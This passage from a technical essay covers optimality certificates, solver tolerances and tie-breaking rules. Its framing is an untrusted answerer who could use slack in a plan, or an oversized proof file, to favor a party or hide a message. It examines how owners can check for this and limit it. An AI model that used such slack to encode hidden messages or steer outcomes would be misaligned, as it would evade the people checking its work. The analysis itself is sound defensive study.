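A hidden message has no effect until someone who knows the code sees the answer. If the clerk's contact at B never sees the shipping plan, the hundred digits do nothing. An unintended leak also needs a reader, who has to know how the algorithm works but doesn't need to have agreed on anything with a sender. Side effects don't depend on a reader, so if the clerk sends everything by B, B earns 1,000 even if nobody looks at the plan again.

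A remedy for hidden messages can therefore fail against favoritism toward B. Keeping the plan secret from outsiders blocks messages to them, but it doesn't change B's revenue. Random changes also leave most of the favoritism in place. If the clerk has assigned all hundred shipments to B and the company reassigns ten of them by coin toss, B still gets about 95.

Suppose the company instead requires exactly fifty shipments by each carrier. This fixes each carrier's revenue at 500, but it leaves about 10^29 plans, enough for a message of 96 binary digits instead of 100. If the company allows only two plans, sending everything by A or everything by B, the clerk's choice can carry only one binary digit, but it still decides which carrier earns the whole 1,000.

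## What it costs to insist on the exact optimum

A company can remove the freedom that a tolerance gives whoever supplies the plan by accepting only exactly optimal plans, but it then needs proof that no cheaper plan exists. A linear programming solver produces this proof along with the plan. For a mixed-integer program, finding the proof can take far more computing time than finding the plan, and for many problems nobody has found one.

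### Checking a linear program by hand

Write a linear program as

minimize cᵀx, subject to Ax ≥ b,

and give each constraint a weight of at least zero, so that the weighted constraints add up to the objective. If y is the list of weights, this means Aᵀy = c. Every feasible plan x then satisfies

cᵀx = yᵀAx ≥ yᵀb.

The inequality holds because x meets every constraint and no weight is negative. So no feasible plan can cost less than yᵀb, a result called *weak duality*. Finding the weights that give the highest bound is itself a linear program, called the *dual*. By *strong duality*, if the original problem has an optimum, the best weights give a bound equal to the optimal cost.

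In the grain problem with B at 11 per ton, two constraints are enough. One is x + y ≥ 100, and the other is A's limit of 80 tons, which is the same as −x ≥ −80. Multiplying the first by 11 and the second by 1 and adding them gives

10x + 11y ≥ 1,020.

The plan (80, 20) costs exactly 1,020, so it is optimal. Checking this took two multiplications and an addition, and standard solvers calculate the weights anyway while computing the plan.

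Slightly wrong weights still give a true bound. With 10.99 in place of 11, the sum is 9.99x + 10.99y ≥ 1,019. Neither tonnage can be negative, so adding 0.01x and 0.01y to the left side keeps the statement true and gives 10x + 11y ≥ 1,019. The checker can then confirm that every plan costs at least 1,019, but not that every plan costs at least 1,020.

Weights can also prove that no plan meets all the constraints, by combining those constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1.

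### Why whole numbers are harder

Pandey (2026) points out in *The Refutation Gap* that calling a plan optimal makes two claims, that its objective value is achievable and that no better plan exists. The plan itself proves the first, but no such object proves the second. In a mixed-integer program, weights on the constraints often can't prove the second claim either, because the relaxation may have a better solution that splits indivisible items.

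Each half belongs to a known complexity class. "Is there a plan that costs at most 1,000?" is in NP, since a plan is quick to check. "Does every plan cost at least 1,000?" is in *coNP*, the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "no" is quick to check, here by showing a plan that costs 999. If a "yes" to every coNP question also had a short proof, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

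Asking whether the lowest cost is exactly 1,000 combines two questions: whether some solution costs at most 1,000, and whether none costs less. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class *DP* for such combinations in 1982. They showed that asking whether the shortest travelling salesman's tour has exactly a given length is as hard as any problem in DP. Short certificates for all such questions would therefore make NP equal to coNP. This is a worst-case result, and a particular problem may still have a short proof.

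### How a search becomes a proof

In practice, the proof usually comes from branch and bound. Suppose a company has to move 4 tons. Truck 1 carries 3 tons and costs 2, and truck 2 carries 2 tons and costs 3. The variables x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the truck goes and 0 if it stays. The company obviously needs both trucks, at a cost of 5, but a solver has to work this out:

1. It solves the relaxation, which allows part of a truck. The cheapest solution uses all of truck 1 and half of truck 2, and costs 3.5. Real plans have whole-number costs, so none costs less than 4.
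2. This doesn't rule out a plan for 4, so the solver splits the problem into plans with and without truck 2.
3. Without truck 2, truck 1 would have to carry 4 tons, which it can't.
4. With truck 2, the relaxation uses two thirds of truck 1 and costs 13/3. Rounding up gives 5.
5. Neither case contains a plan cheaper than 5, so the plan with both trucks is optimal.

Szeider's *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers* (2026) gives an eight-line proof for a problem with these numbers. In the table, "load" stands for the constraint 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4.

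| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 7/2 | 3/2 × load − 5/2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) |
| 2 | 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 4 | Round up line 1 |
| 3 | x₂ ≤ 0 | Assumption |
| 4 | 0 ≤ −1/2, an absurdity | 3/2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) − 1/2 × load + line 3 |
| 5 | x₂ ≥ 1 | Assumption |
| 6 | 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 13/3 | 2/3 × load + 5/3 × line 5 |
| 7 | 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 5 | Round up line 6 |
| 8 | 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 5, with no assumption | Lines 4 and 7 cover both cases |

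A checker can read this from top to bottom, and only has to multiply, add, round and track which lines depend on which assumption. It doesn't need the reason the solver split on truck 2.

Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy introduced this format, called VIPR, in *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016). They also wrote a program that deletes unnecessary lines, such as the first two above. The program shrank one proof from 10 gigabytes to 8 kilobytes. The solver had proved the final bound before its first split, so the proof didn't need anything it later derived about the bound.

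Other proofs can't shrink like this, because they have to cover an enormous number of cases. Robert Jeroslow published a famous example in 1974. Suppose someone has to make up exactly 101 kilograms from 101 identical 2-kilogram weights and one 1-kilogram weight, and wants to avoid using the small one. They can't avoid it, since the large weights always add up to an even number. But the relaxation allows fifty and a half large weights. A solver that only splits on whether to use a particular weight can't rule out a solution without the small one until it has decided to use 51 large weights or to leave out 51. Its search tree therefore has at least 2^51 ends, or about 2 × 10^15.

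The rounding rule proves the same thing in a few lines. Without the small weight, the number of large weights would have to be at least 50.5 and at most 50.5. Rounding gives at least 51 and at most 50, which is impossible. The work needed to prove an optimum therefore depends on the solver's methods as well as on the problem.

### Proof files and their checkers

Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to about sixteen digits. They can't produce a proof that another program could check exactly. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes the first public version of SCIP that can solve mixed-integer programs without any numerical tolerance. This version still uses fast floating-point arithmetic where it can round in a safe direction, and it can write a VIPR proof while it solves the problem.

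Of 350 test runs that at least one version of SCIP finished within two hours, the exact mode finished 161 and the ordinary solver 342. On the runs that both finished, the exact mode took about seven times as long. Roughly half of that slowdown, measured as a multiple, comes from features that the exact mode doesn't have yet. The exact mode's proofs also have gaps. They start from the problem as SCIP has simplified it, and according to the SCIP documentation, they are incomplete if the solver adds cutting planes, which it does by default.

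An owner can also use an untrusted solver to help produce a proof. Szeider's program runs its own branch-and-bound search and uses Gurobi to find the weights in each case. It converts Gurobi's rounded decimals into simple fractions, repairs small mismatches as in the 1,019 example, and checks the result exactly. If the check fails, it tries more precise fractions. Because of this check, a wrong answer from Gurobi can make the proof fail but can't make a false proof pass.

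Szeider tried both approaches on 223 standard benchmark problems, with an hour for each. Exact SCIP certified 33, the new program certified 21, and together they certified 47. On one problem that both solved, SCIP's proof was 4.8 gigabytes and the new program's was about 1 gigabyte. *Exact Optimality Certification of QPLIB 2096 through Complete Set Partitioning* (2026) takes a similar approach to a single benchmark problem, using a floating-point solver to suggest an answer and exact arithmetic to check it.

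Checkable proofs take much less time to write and check when every variable is a yes-or-no decision and all the numbers are whole. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues use a proof format called VeriPB for such problems in *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization*. CakePB, a program formally verified down to its machine code, then checks the proof. With the solver RoundingSat, writing the proof added 2.7% to the solving time in the median case, and checking took 1.43 times as long as solving. The slowest check took 19 times as long as solving, and one proof was too big for a 100-gigabyte disk. Koops and colleagues note that before this work, writing a proof could slow a solver more than tenfold, and checking could take about a thousand times as long as solving. The 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition has an optimization track that requires these proofs.

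Some proofs of optimality take far more time or storage than the median proof. In *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025), writing the proof added 19% to the solver's running time in the median case, but for a tenth of the problems the solver took more than 4.6 times as long. Pandey certified 121 results about the smallest circuits for certain calculations. The median proof was 1.1 megabytes, while the largest was 301 megabytes and took more than seven minutes to check. Four of the proofs seemed impossible to check at first, but all four passed after Pandey removed a time limit.

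Proofs also catch mistakes. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) describes a solver that uses other solvers as components and logs proofs of the results. The logs exposed nine false reports of optimality from Gurobi, on four problems, and four wrong results from the exact version of SCIP. Exact arithmetic doesn't prevent programming errors, so a proof is useful even when the solver has no tolerances.

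The largest recent proofs come from mathematics. Chvátal's conjecture concerns collections of sets that also include every subset of their members. It says that you can get the largest possible group of members in which every two overlap by choosing one element and taking every member that contains it. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (Looney, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) proves this for sets drawn from eight elements. An earlier team had solved the case with exact SCIP in 5.2 days, but estimated that a proof file would exceed a terabyte, too much for the checker. Looney and colleagues split the problem into 38 parts and got 14 gigabytes of proofs, which the checker confirmed in 33 minutes. Writing the proofs roughly doubled the solving time, from 5.1 to 11.5 hours of computation. The machine-checked proofs cover the 38 parts, but the rules for splitting the problem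 rest on an ordinary mathematical proof.

An owner can require the answerer to supply a proof that the plan is optimal. The answerer then does the search, and the owner only has to check the proof instead of trusting the claim. But the same optimum usually has many valid proofs, so the answerer can choose among them, and a gigabyte of proof can hide a much longer message than the plan can. The owner can prevent this by having a program check the file and delete it before anyone else can read it.

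### A walk to 81,998 bars

In travelling-salesman problems, finding an optimal tour and proving it optimal can take very different amounts of work. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998* describes the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, which takes 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days. William Cook and three colleagues proved the tour optimal in 2025. The problem is the largest on real roads that anyone has solved to proven optimality.

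According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Keld Helsgaun, a specialist in finding good tours, received the table of walking times on December 10, 2024. Within an hour Helsgaun had found a tour 0.09% longer than the optimum, and the next day one of optimal length. Proving that this tour was optimal took about two more months and did not make it any shorter.

There are about 2 × 10^367,308 possible tours, too many to compare one by one, so the team used a relaxation that allows fractions of a link between two bars. The links at each bar must add up to two, one to arrive and one to leave. The links between any group of bars and the rest must add up to at least two, or the tour could split into separate loops. The solver kept adding constraints that every real tour satisfies but the current fractional solution did not. This raised the lower bound until branch and bound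 could finish.

The table compares this proof with four earlier ones. Computing time is the team's rough estimate of how long a single processor core would have needed.

| Stops | Year | Cases in the search | Computing time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years | 10 months |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years | 18 months |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years | 6 months |
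| 40,426 Japanese convenience stores | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years | 2 months |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years | 3 months |

The team put much more effort into each case in the Korean problem, which kept the number of cases small. They can't rule out that the method did well on this example by luck, because repeating such a computation many times is impractical.

The Japanese problem followed the same pattern. Helsgaun found a tour in sixteen hours, and according to the University of Waterloo, proving that no shorter one exists took about two months.

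### What "optimal" means in a solver's log

Few companies use 44 years of computing time to prove that a solution is exactly optimal, and most solvers don't attempt such a proof by default. *What is the Best Way to Do Something?* (2025) shows that Gurobi's log can contain the line "Optimal solution found (tolerance 1.00e-04)" when it finishes. That tolerance is a relative gap of 0.01%, which would allow up to 26 minutes of extra walking on the Korean tour.

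Solvers also have tolerances for the constraints. *From Global Optimization to Exact Coordinates* (2026) lists Gurobi's defaults, which let a constraint be off by up to 0.000001 and count a number as whole if it is within 0.00001 of a whole number. Even tolerances this small can matter. Suppose a depot can ship up to 1,000,000 kilograms if it is open and nothing if it is closed, and the model multiplies the limit by a variable that is 1 for open and 0 for closed. If the solver sets that variable to 0.00001, the depot counts as closed but can still ship 10 kilograms.

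A solver can report a result better than the true optimum. *From Global Optimization to Exact Coordinates* studies how to place points in a square so that the smallest triangle between any three is as large as possible. For eight points, Gurobi reported an area of 0.07237703, but the true maximum is about 0.07237642. In *State-of-the-art Methods for Pseudo-Boolean Solving with SCIP* (2025), a constraint required a sum of exactly 5,842,800. A solution that missed this sum by 2 would have passed, because the tolerance was relative to the size of the number. The researchers switched to an absolute tolerance and rounded each solution before checking it.

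These errors can be systematic. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) reports that some solvers tend to use the constraint tolerance to improve the objective, so even an answerer without aims can exploit a loose check. The researchers made the constraints slightly stricter than necessary, then adjusted each solution until it met the original constraints in standard computer arithmetic with zero tolerance. If a plan uses only whole numbers, a checker can often avoid the problem more simply by rounding the plan and recalculating every constraint exactly.

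### The last part of the gap

A solver can discard a case once the case's lower bound is within the tolerance of the best plan found so far. With a tighter tolerance, it has to split more cases, each into two new ones. The extra work therefore often goes into proving that the plan meets the tolerance, and leaves the plan unchanged.

*B³-PWL* (2026) tightened the stopping gap on 43 test problems from 1% to 0.5% and then to 0.1%. The plans hardly changed, but the smaller gaps took substantially more computation to close. *A Compact Weight-Space Integer Programming Formulation for Balanced Minimum Evolution* (2026) tests a solver for finding the evolutionary tree that best fits a set of genetic distances. On two sets of real data, the solver never proved its result optimal within the one-hour limit, and on a third it did so in only one of three runs. Every run without a proof still stopped within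 1% of the optimum. A rival solver proved the optimum in all of these cases, so the difficulty came partly from the method.

Grid operators are constrained more by deadlines than by the cost of computing. In 2008, Sioshansi and colleagues wrote that operators could not solve their full scheduling problems exactly in the few hours available. PJM's solver stopped when it ran out of time or when the optimality gap fell below a threshold. To find the true optimum for their own study, the researchers had to set the solver's gap and integrality tolerances to zero.

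If the solver is honest and the owner only cares about cost, this extra time is mostly wasted. It can still be worth spending if the owner doesn't trust the solver, who could otherwise choose any plan within the unproved gap.

### Ties and rounded data

A proof of optimality doesn't show that the optimum is unique. The Korean proof shows that no tour takes less than 15,386,177 seconds, but more than one tour could take exactly that long. Since the walking times are whole seconds, a tie wouldn't be surprising. To rule one out, the team would also have to prove that every other tour takes at least a second longer. Electricity schedules can tie too, as in the fifteen-plant market, so even a solver with no tolerance would not always determine what each power station earns.

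The proof also depends on the data. The walking times in the Korean problem are estimates from mapping software. If each estimate is off by about a second, independently of the others, then comparing two tours that differ in 5,000 links involves 10,000 uncertain times, and the calculated difference between the tours is off by about 100 seconds. A tour that is shortest by one second in the table may therefore not be the shortest on foot. Electricity schedules have a similar problem because they minimize the costs that plant owners state in their offers, which may not be their real costs.

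Proof checkers can only partly verify that a model matches the real problem. *PBLean* (2026) brings VeriPB proofs into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and also proves that the solver's constraints correctly express the original mathematical problem. Such a proof cannot show that the input data are accurate, for example that a walk takes 190 seconds. *RPX* (2026) certifies that one version of a mixed-integer program correctly replaces another, but leaves a separate check to determine whether the model matches what its owner described in words.

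An exact optimum of an inexact model can still be useful against an untrusted answerer. If the optimum is unique, the data determine the answer and leave the answerer no choice, even if another plan would have been slightly better in reality. But this gives more influence to whoever supplies the data. If carrier A charges 10.00 per shipment and carrier B charges 10.01, the only optimal plan sends all hundred shipments by A. A clerk who enters A's price as 10.02 moves all of them to B, and the proof of optimality will still pass every check.

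## Rules that pick one optimum and what they cost to compute

Even when an answer must be proved optimal, whoever supplies it can still choose among tied plans. The problem's owner can remove that freedom by publishing a *tie-breaking rule* before anyone starts solving, so that only one plan counts as correct. Following such a rule takes little computation in linear programs. In mixed-integer programs, it can multiply the number of hard computations, and some rules require more precision than ordinary computer arithmetic provides.

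### One criterion after another

A *lexicographic rule* applies a list of criteria in order of priority, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. The solver minimizes the first criterion f₁ to find its best value V₁. It then adds the constraint f₁(x) ≤ V₁, minimizes f₂, and continues down the list in the same way.

If both carriers in the grain problem charge 10 per ton, the first criterion could be cost and the second could be A's tonnage. The first run narrows the choice to the edge between (80, 20) and (20, 80), and the second selects (20, 80). Both runs are linear programs. With n variables, n linear criteria are enough to determine a single plan, provided none is a combination of the others, and fewer are often enough.

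In a mixed-integer program, a second criterion may leave one optimal plan or a huge number of them. Suppose both carriers charge 10 for each of the hundred shipments. Only the all-A plan remains if the second criterion is to send as few shipments as possible by B, but about 10^29 plans remain if it is to split the shipments evenly. To guarantee a single plan, the company can give every shipment its own criterion. Shipment 1 goes by A if any optimal plan sends it that way, then shipment 2 goes by A if any of the remaining plans sends it that way, and so on. If each plan is written as a string of a hundred letters, A or B, this rule selects the optimal plan that comes first alphabetically.

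Finding that plan can take up to 100 further runs, each possibly as hard as the original problem. The solver can skip a run whenever its current plan sends the next shipment by A, since that plan shows that A is possible.

Some problems need no further runs. A program can find a minimum spanning tree by going through the links from shortest to longest and keeping each one that doesn't close a loop. If it takes links of equal length in the order of their numbers, it always returns the same tree, and it takes almost the same time as it would without this rule.

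Other lexicographic rules rank people by how badly off they are. Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, study the rule that makes the smallest score as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Of the outcomes (5, 2, 4), (2, 6, 3) and (8, 7, 1), it rejects the third because its smallest score is 1 rather than 2, and then selects the first over the second because its second smallest score is 4 rather than 3. They prove that the rule selects exactly one outcome if the set of possible outcomes is closed, bounded and convex (a convex set contains every blend of its members). Among the cheapest grain plans, the rule gives each carrier 50 tons. With a hundred indivisible shipments, it gives each carrier fifty but doesn't determine which fifty.

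### A small error at each step

Solvers rarely reach the exact optimum at each step, and errors in early steps can ruin later ones. Abernethy and colleagues prove that for some convex sets, an arbitrarily small error per step can lead to a final answer far from the correct one.

This can happen with three scores maximized in a fixed order. Here the possible outcomes are (0, 0, 1), every outcome (−s², s, 0) with s between 0 and 1, and all blends of these. The best first score is 0, and the exact rule selects (0, 0, 1). If the solver may miss the best first score by up to 0.0001, it can reach (−0.0001, 0.01, 0). This has the highest second score available, so the rule selects it and the third score falls from 1 to 0. With any smaller tolerance t > 0, the second score can rise to √t and the third still falls to 0.

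Abernethy and colleagues prove that, under their own rule, this can't happen on a bounded set with flat sides, such as the feasible region of a linear program, once the tolerance is small enough. How small depends on the data. If the only corners are (0, 0, 1) and (−0.0001, 0.01, 0), a tolerance of 0.0001 still leads to the second corner, while a tolerance of 0.000001 keeps the third score at 0.99.

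### One weighted sum

The company can also combine all the criteria into one weighted objective and solve once. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on a lower-priority criterion can make up for a loss on a higher-priority one.

Combining ordered criteria into one weighted score works well when the list of criteria is short. In *Maximum Matchings in Graphs for Allocating Kidney Paired Donation*, Gentry, Mankowski and colleagues (2017) consider patients who must swap donors in twos because their own willing donors are incompatible. The planner wants as many transplants as possible, and only then short journeys and good tissue matches. Suppose there can be at most 40 swaps. If each swap earns 1,000 points plus a quality score from 0 to 24, quality adds at most 960 points, so a plan with one more swap always scores higher. Gentry and colleagues prove that suitable weights can guarantee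 this order, and they extend the method to put medically urgent patients first. South Korea's registry instead applied its ordered criteria by listing every feasible allocation, in pools of up to 39 pairs. Gentry and colleagues warn that this approach would fail in a registry of even moderate size.

A full ordering of the hundred shipments needs much larger weights. If sending shipment 100 by B adds 1 point, sending shipment 99 by B must add more than that, so at least 2 points. Shipment 98 must outweigh both combined, so it needs at least 4. The weights keep doubling until shipment 1 adds 2^99 points, or about 6.3 × 10^29. One unit on the shipping bill must outweigh all the points combined, so the company also has to multiply the bill by 2^100.

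Standard floating-point numbers hold 53 significant binary digits. If shipment 1 has to go by B, the total is at least 2^99 points, and floating-point numbers of that size are 2^47 apart. The weights of the last 47 shipments are all smaller than this spacing, so changing how one of them travels may not change the computed total.

Exact arithmetic would fix the rounding, but with an ordinary optimality gap the rule would still fail to pick a single plan. The all-A plan has a combined total of 1,000 × 2^100, so a gap of 0.01% allows an extra 0.1 × 2^100 points. About a tenth of all 2^100 plans fall within that gap.

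As a compromise, the company can settle the shipments in five blocks of twenty. The largest weight is then 2^19, or 524,288, and the company needs five more runs instead of a hundred.

Rules that start with the worst-off have the same problem. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, reject a weighted sum because its weights differ so much in size that the calculation becomes numerically unstable. They solve a sequence of mixed-integer programs instead. On a healthcare problem and a disaster-planning problem, each setting of the trade-off between fairness and efficiency took between a fraction of a second and 18 seconds to solve.

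Abernethy and colleagues analyze a smooth alternative, which is to minimize

exp(−cx₁) + exp(−cx₂) + … + exp(−cxₙ).

If c is large, the smallest score dominates the sum, so the solver raises it first. The two smallest scores fall short of their correct values by at most roughly (log n)/c. The other scores can remain far from their correct values even when c is very large and the possible outcomes form a single line segment.

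### Small changes to the costs

Plans that tie at the stated costs usually stop tying if the costs change slightly. Abraham Charnes used a similar idea in 1952 to stop the simplex method from endlessly repeating the same steps at a corner where surplus constraints meet. He shifted the limits in the constraints by amounts built from powers of a tiny number ε. George Dantzig, Alex Orden and Philip Wolfe published a version in 1955 that never gives ε a value. It stores the ordinary number and the multiples of ε, ε² and so on as a list, and compares lists entry by entry. Shifting the limits makes the prices in the certificate unique. To make the plan unique, a solver can shift the costs in the same way.

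For the shipments, the company could raise B's price by ε for shipment 1, by ε² for shipment 2, and so on. With ε = 1/2, the surcharges halve each time, so this is the weighted sum in smaller units. It has the same weakness, because a standard computer rounds B's price back to exactly 10 from shipment 50 onwards. In a linear program, keeping ε as a symbol avoids this but adds some arithmetic to each step. A mixed-integer solver would need exact arithmetic or separate runs.

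Random surcharges don't need such extreme numbers. Suppose the company draws a surcharge on B for each shipment from 10,000 evenly spaced values between −0.005 and 0.005. The surcharges are too small to offset a one-unit difference in the bill, so they only break ties between plans.

The random surcharges almost always leave a single best plan. If the other 99 surcharges are fixed, the best plan that sends shipment 17 by A and the best plan that sends it by B can tie for only one value of that shipment's surcharge, and the chance of drawing that value is at most one in 10,000. Two different plans that tied for best would differ in at least one shipment, and that shipment would have such a tie. Over a hundred shipments, the chance of a tie for best is therefore at most 1%. Computer scientists call this result the *isolation lemma*.

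The company gives up control over which tied plan wins, and it has to solve the problem more precisely. With whole-number prices, a plan costing 1,000 is optimal if the solver can prove that no plan costs 999 or less. With the surcharges, two plans can differ by a millionth, so the solver has to prove its plan optimal to within about one part in a billion. The company should also draw the surcharges itself, since an answerer could keep redrawing them until B got the shipments it wanted.

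### The shortest of the tied plans

Another rule selects the optimal plan with the least squared length, x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ². In a linear program this plan is unique. If two different optimal plans x and y tied for the least squared length, the plan halfway between them would also be optimal, and its squared length would be lower by ‖x − y‖²/4. The same argument works for any *strictly convex* second objective, meaning one whose value halfway between two different plans is always below the average of their values.

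On the grain problem with equal prices, the rule selects (50, 50), which has a squared length of 5,000, compared with 6,800 at each end of the edge. Finding this plan means solving a convex quadratic program, which solvers can do in polynomial time.

Olvi Mangasarian and Robert Meyer showed in 1979 that one run can be enough. If the solver minimizes

cost + (δ/2) × squared length,

then for every sufficiently small positive δ the answer is exactly the shortest optimal plan. With B at 11 per ton, the only optimum is (80, 20), and the combined objective returns it for any δ up to 1/60. If δ is 1/20, it returns (60, 40), which costs 20 more. The safe limit depends on the data, and the company may not know it in advance.

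The result also depends on the units. If the company records A's grain in tons and B's in kilograms, B's share dominates the squared length, and the rule selects (80, 20) even though the prices are equal.

The rule is much less able to single out one optimum when the variables are yes-or-no decisions. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, a plan's squared length is the number of shipments that go by B. If each carrier must get exactly fifty, all 10^29 plans have a squared length of 50. A plan halfway between two of these would be shorter, but it would split shipments between the carriers.

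### How hard it is to find the selected plan

Theorists compare these tasks by how many NP questions a program would need answered, assuming each answer is instant. The shortest tour of the 81,998 Korean bars takes less than 2^24 seconds, so 24 questions of the form "Is there a tour of at most this length?", each halving the range, would find the exact length. One more question, "Are there two different tours of this length?", would settle whether the best tour is unique.

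Papadimitriou proved in 1984 that deciding whether a travelling-salesman problem has a unique optimal tour is complete for the class *P^NP*, as Gilboa, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) recount in *Complexity of Unambiguous Problems in $\Sigma_2^P$*. This class contains every yes-or-no problem that a program can solve in polynomial time if it can get answers to NP questions. "Complete" means that the uniqueness problem is as hard as any problem in the class. *Uniqueness in quadratic and hyperbolic 0-1 programming problems* (2013) proves the same for problems with a quadratic objective and yes-or-no variables.

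Mark Krentel's 1988 work covers problems whose answer is a number or a plan. Finding the length of the shortest tour is complete for the corresponding class of calculations. Finding the size of the largest *clique*, a group of people who all know each other, takes far fewer questions. Among n people the size is at most n, so repeatedly halving the range finds it in about log₂ n questions. According to Chen and Toda's *On the Complexity of Computing Optimal Solutions*, Krentel's results imply that the tour problem is strictly harder than the clique problem unless P = NP.

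Krentel also studied the rule that takes the first solution in dictionary order. Buhrman, Kadin and Thierauf (1994), in *Functions Computable with Nonadaptive Queries to NP*, describe his result that, for logic problems with true-or-false variables, finding this solution is complete for the same class as finding the shortest tour. They also cite a proof that one call to a program that finds *some* solution isn't enough to find the first, unless NP = coNP. Repeated calls are enough, as in the hundred runs for the shipments.

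Taking the middle solution in dictionary order is apparently much harder than taking the first, though it might sound more neutral. Buhrman and colleagues cite a result that puts the problem in a complexity class based on questions such as whether more than half of all possible choices work.

If any optimum will do and the costs are small whole numbers, a program can use a randomized method by Chen and Toda to send all its questions at once. The method has to break ties because, if each question is only whether some optimal plan sends a given shipment by B, the answers may come from different plans and not fit together. To break them, it adds random conditions. Each condition picks about half the shipments at random and requires an even number of them to go by B, which removes about half of the remaining plans. With a probability of at least one in four, exactly one optimal plan is left after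 some number of conditions, and the answers at that point all describe that plan. Repeating the draw makes failure very unlikely, though different draws may lead to different optima.

No such shortcut is known for finding the first optimum in dictionary order. A deterministic one would work for every problem in Krentel's class.

### What a checker has to confirm

Checking the selected plan can be much simpler than finding it. The checker needs proof only that no feasible plan either costs less than the supplied plan or costs the same and comes earlier in the order. A single such plan would refute this claim, so the claim belongs to coNP, as does ordinary optimality.

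Suppose both carriers charge 10 and A has room for only sixty shipments. The rule selects the plan that sends shipments 1 to 60 by A and the rest by B. Any earlier plan would match this one up to some shipment after the sixtieth and then send that shipment by A, which would give A at least 61 shipments and exceed its limit. This argument replaces the forty runs a solver might have needed.

Not every problem has such a short proof. In *The Complexity of Generating and Checking Proofs of Membership*, Buhrman and Thierauf consider logic problems in which the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. They show that confirming that a given solution beats all others is coNP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in coNP. *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in OT* explains that confirming that no tour is shorter than a given length is also coNP-complete. Requiring a particular tied plan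 therefore makes the proof longer but doesn't move it into a harder class.

In a linear program, the checker can repeat the weighted-constraint calculation once for each criterion. A similar inequality can prove that a solution has the least squared length. Every cheapest grain plan ships exactly 100 tons, and x² + y² is always at least (x + y)²/2, so the squared length of any cheapest plan is at least 5,000.

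Proof formats for yes-or-no problems can already express dictionary order, though researchers developed this feature to prove that solvers can safely discard mirror-image solutions. The older method compares two solutions in a single inequality with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on. Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2025) note in *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* that these weights take at least n² binary digits for n variables. For 100,000 variables, one inequality would fill at least 1.25 gigabytes.

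The method of Anders and colleagues adds a variable for each position that records whether the two solutions agree up to that point. A few short constraints per position then enforce the order at the first disagreement, so the description grows only in proportion to n. On problems from solver competitions, the VeriPB checker could finish 95 proofs only with the new encoding and 8 only with the old one. For the formally verified checker CakePB, the numbers were 97 and 30. These proofs confirm only that the solver hasn't discarded every solution, but their encoding could also state, without enormous weights, that a particular solution comes first.

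*Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (Jabs, Berg and colleagues, 2025) presents the first such proofs for problems with several objectives. The solver looks for every achievable combination of objective values in which no value can be lowered without raising another. In the paper's small example with two objectives, these combinations are (4, 8), (5, 6) and (6, 3). Giving priority to the first objective selects (4, 8), and giving priority to the second selects (6, 3). The list includes the best combination under any order of priority, so one proof covers every order.

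Jabs and colleagues tested the method on 300 problems with two to five objectives. Writing the proof added between 14% and 29% to the average solving time, depending on the algorithm. Checking the proof took on average between 19 and 48 times as long as solving. The proofs guarantee one solution for each combination of scores. If several solutions have the same scores on every objective, whoever supplies the answer can still choose among them.

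### Keeping the tolerance and taking the first plan

An owner who wants to keep a tolerance but leave the answerer no choice could ask for the first plan in dictionary order whose cost is within the tolerance. Only one plan can be first, so the result is unique.

The selected plan may also cost more than necessary. Suppose B charges 11, the tolerance is 1%, and the order puts B before A. The first acceptable plan sends shipments 1 to 10 by B, the most the tolerance allows, and the rest by A. It costs 1,010, although the all-A plan is known to cost 1,000. If the order puts A first, the rule selects the all-A plan, and the tolerance adds nothing to the cost.

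Even with the tolerance, the checker has to know that no earlier plan costs 1,010 or less, which can be as hard to prove as optimality. For example, we can add to any problem an emergency courier who can always do the whole job for exactly the permitted cost, and place the courier's plan last in the order. Confirming that this plan is the first acceptable one then means proving that no ordinary plan meets the limit, which is the same kind of proof that optimality requires.

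In practice, the search can be easier or harder than finding the optimum. If the first plan in the order is cheap enough, the checker needs no further proof. A solver can normally discard any case that can't beat its best plan, but under this rule it has to keep cases that cost up to 1% more than the optimum, unless it can show that they contain no earlier plan.

If the owner sets the cost limit at 2% above the best proven lower bound, the selected plan depends on when the solver stops. A longer run that raises the bound from 990 to 1,000 also raises B's share from nine shipments to twenty. A fixed budget, such as 1,010, avoids this problem and doesn't require anyone to know the optimal cost.

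### When the data change slightly

A tie-breaking rule doesn't prevent jumps like the one the clerk caused by entering a slightly wrong price. In the grain problem, cutting B's price from 10.01 to 9.99 moves 60 tons to B under any such rule, because each of these prices has only one optimum and the rule affects the choice only at exactly 10.00.

The company can reduce the jump if it accepts a slightly higher bill. It can add a fixed penalty of 0.005 × (x² + y²) to the cost, or it can take the plan with the smallest squared length among all plans within 1% of the lowest cost. The second method also gives a unique answer, because the accepted set of a linear program is convex. The table shows how many of the 100 tons go by A.

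| B's price per ton | Cheapest, then least squared length | Cost plus fixed penalty | Within 1%, then least squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
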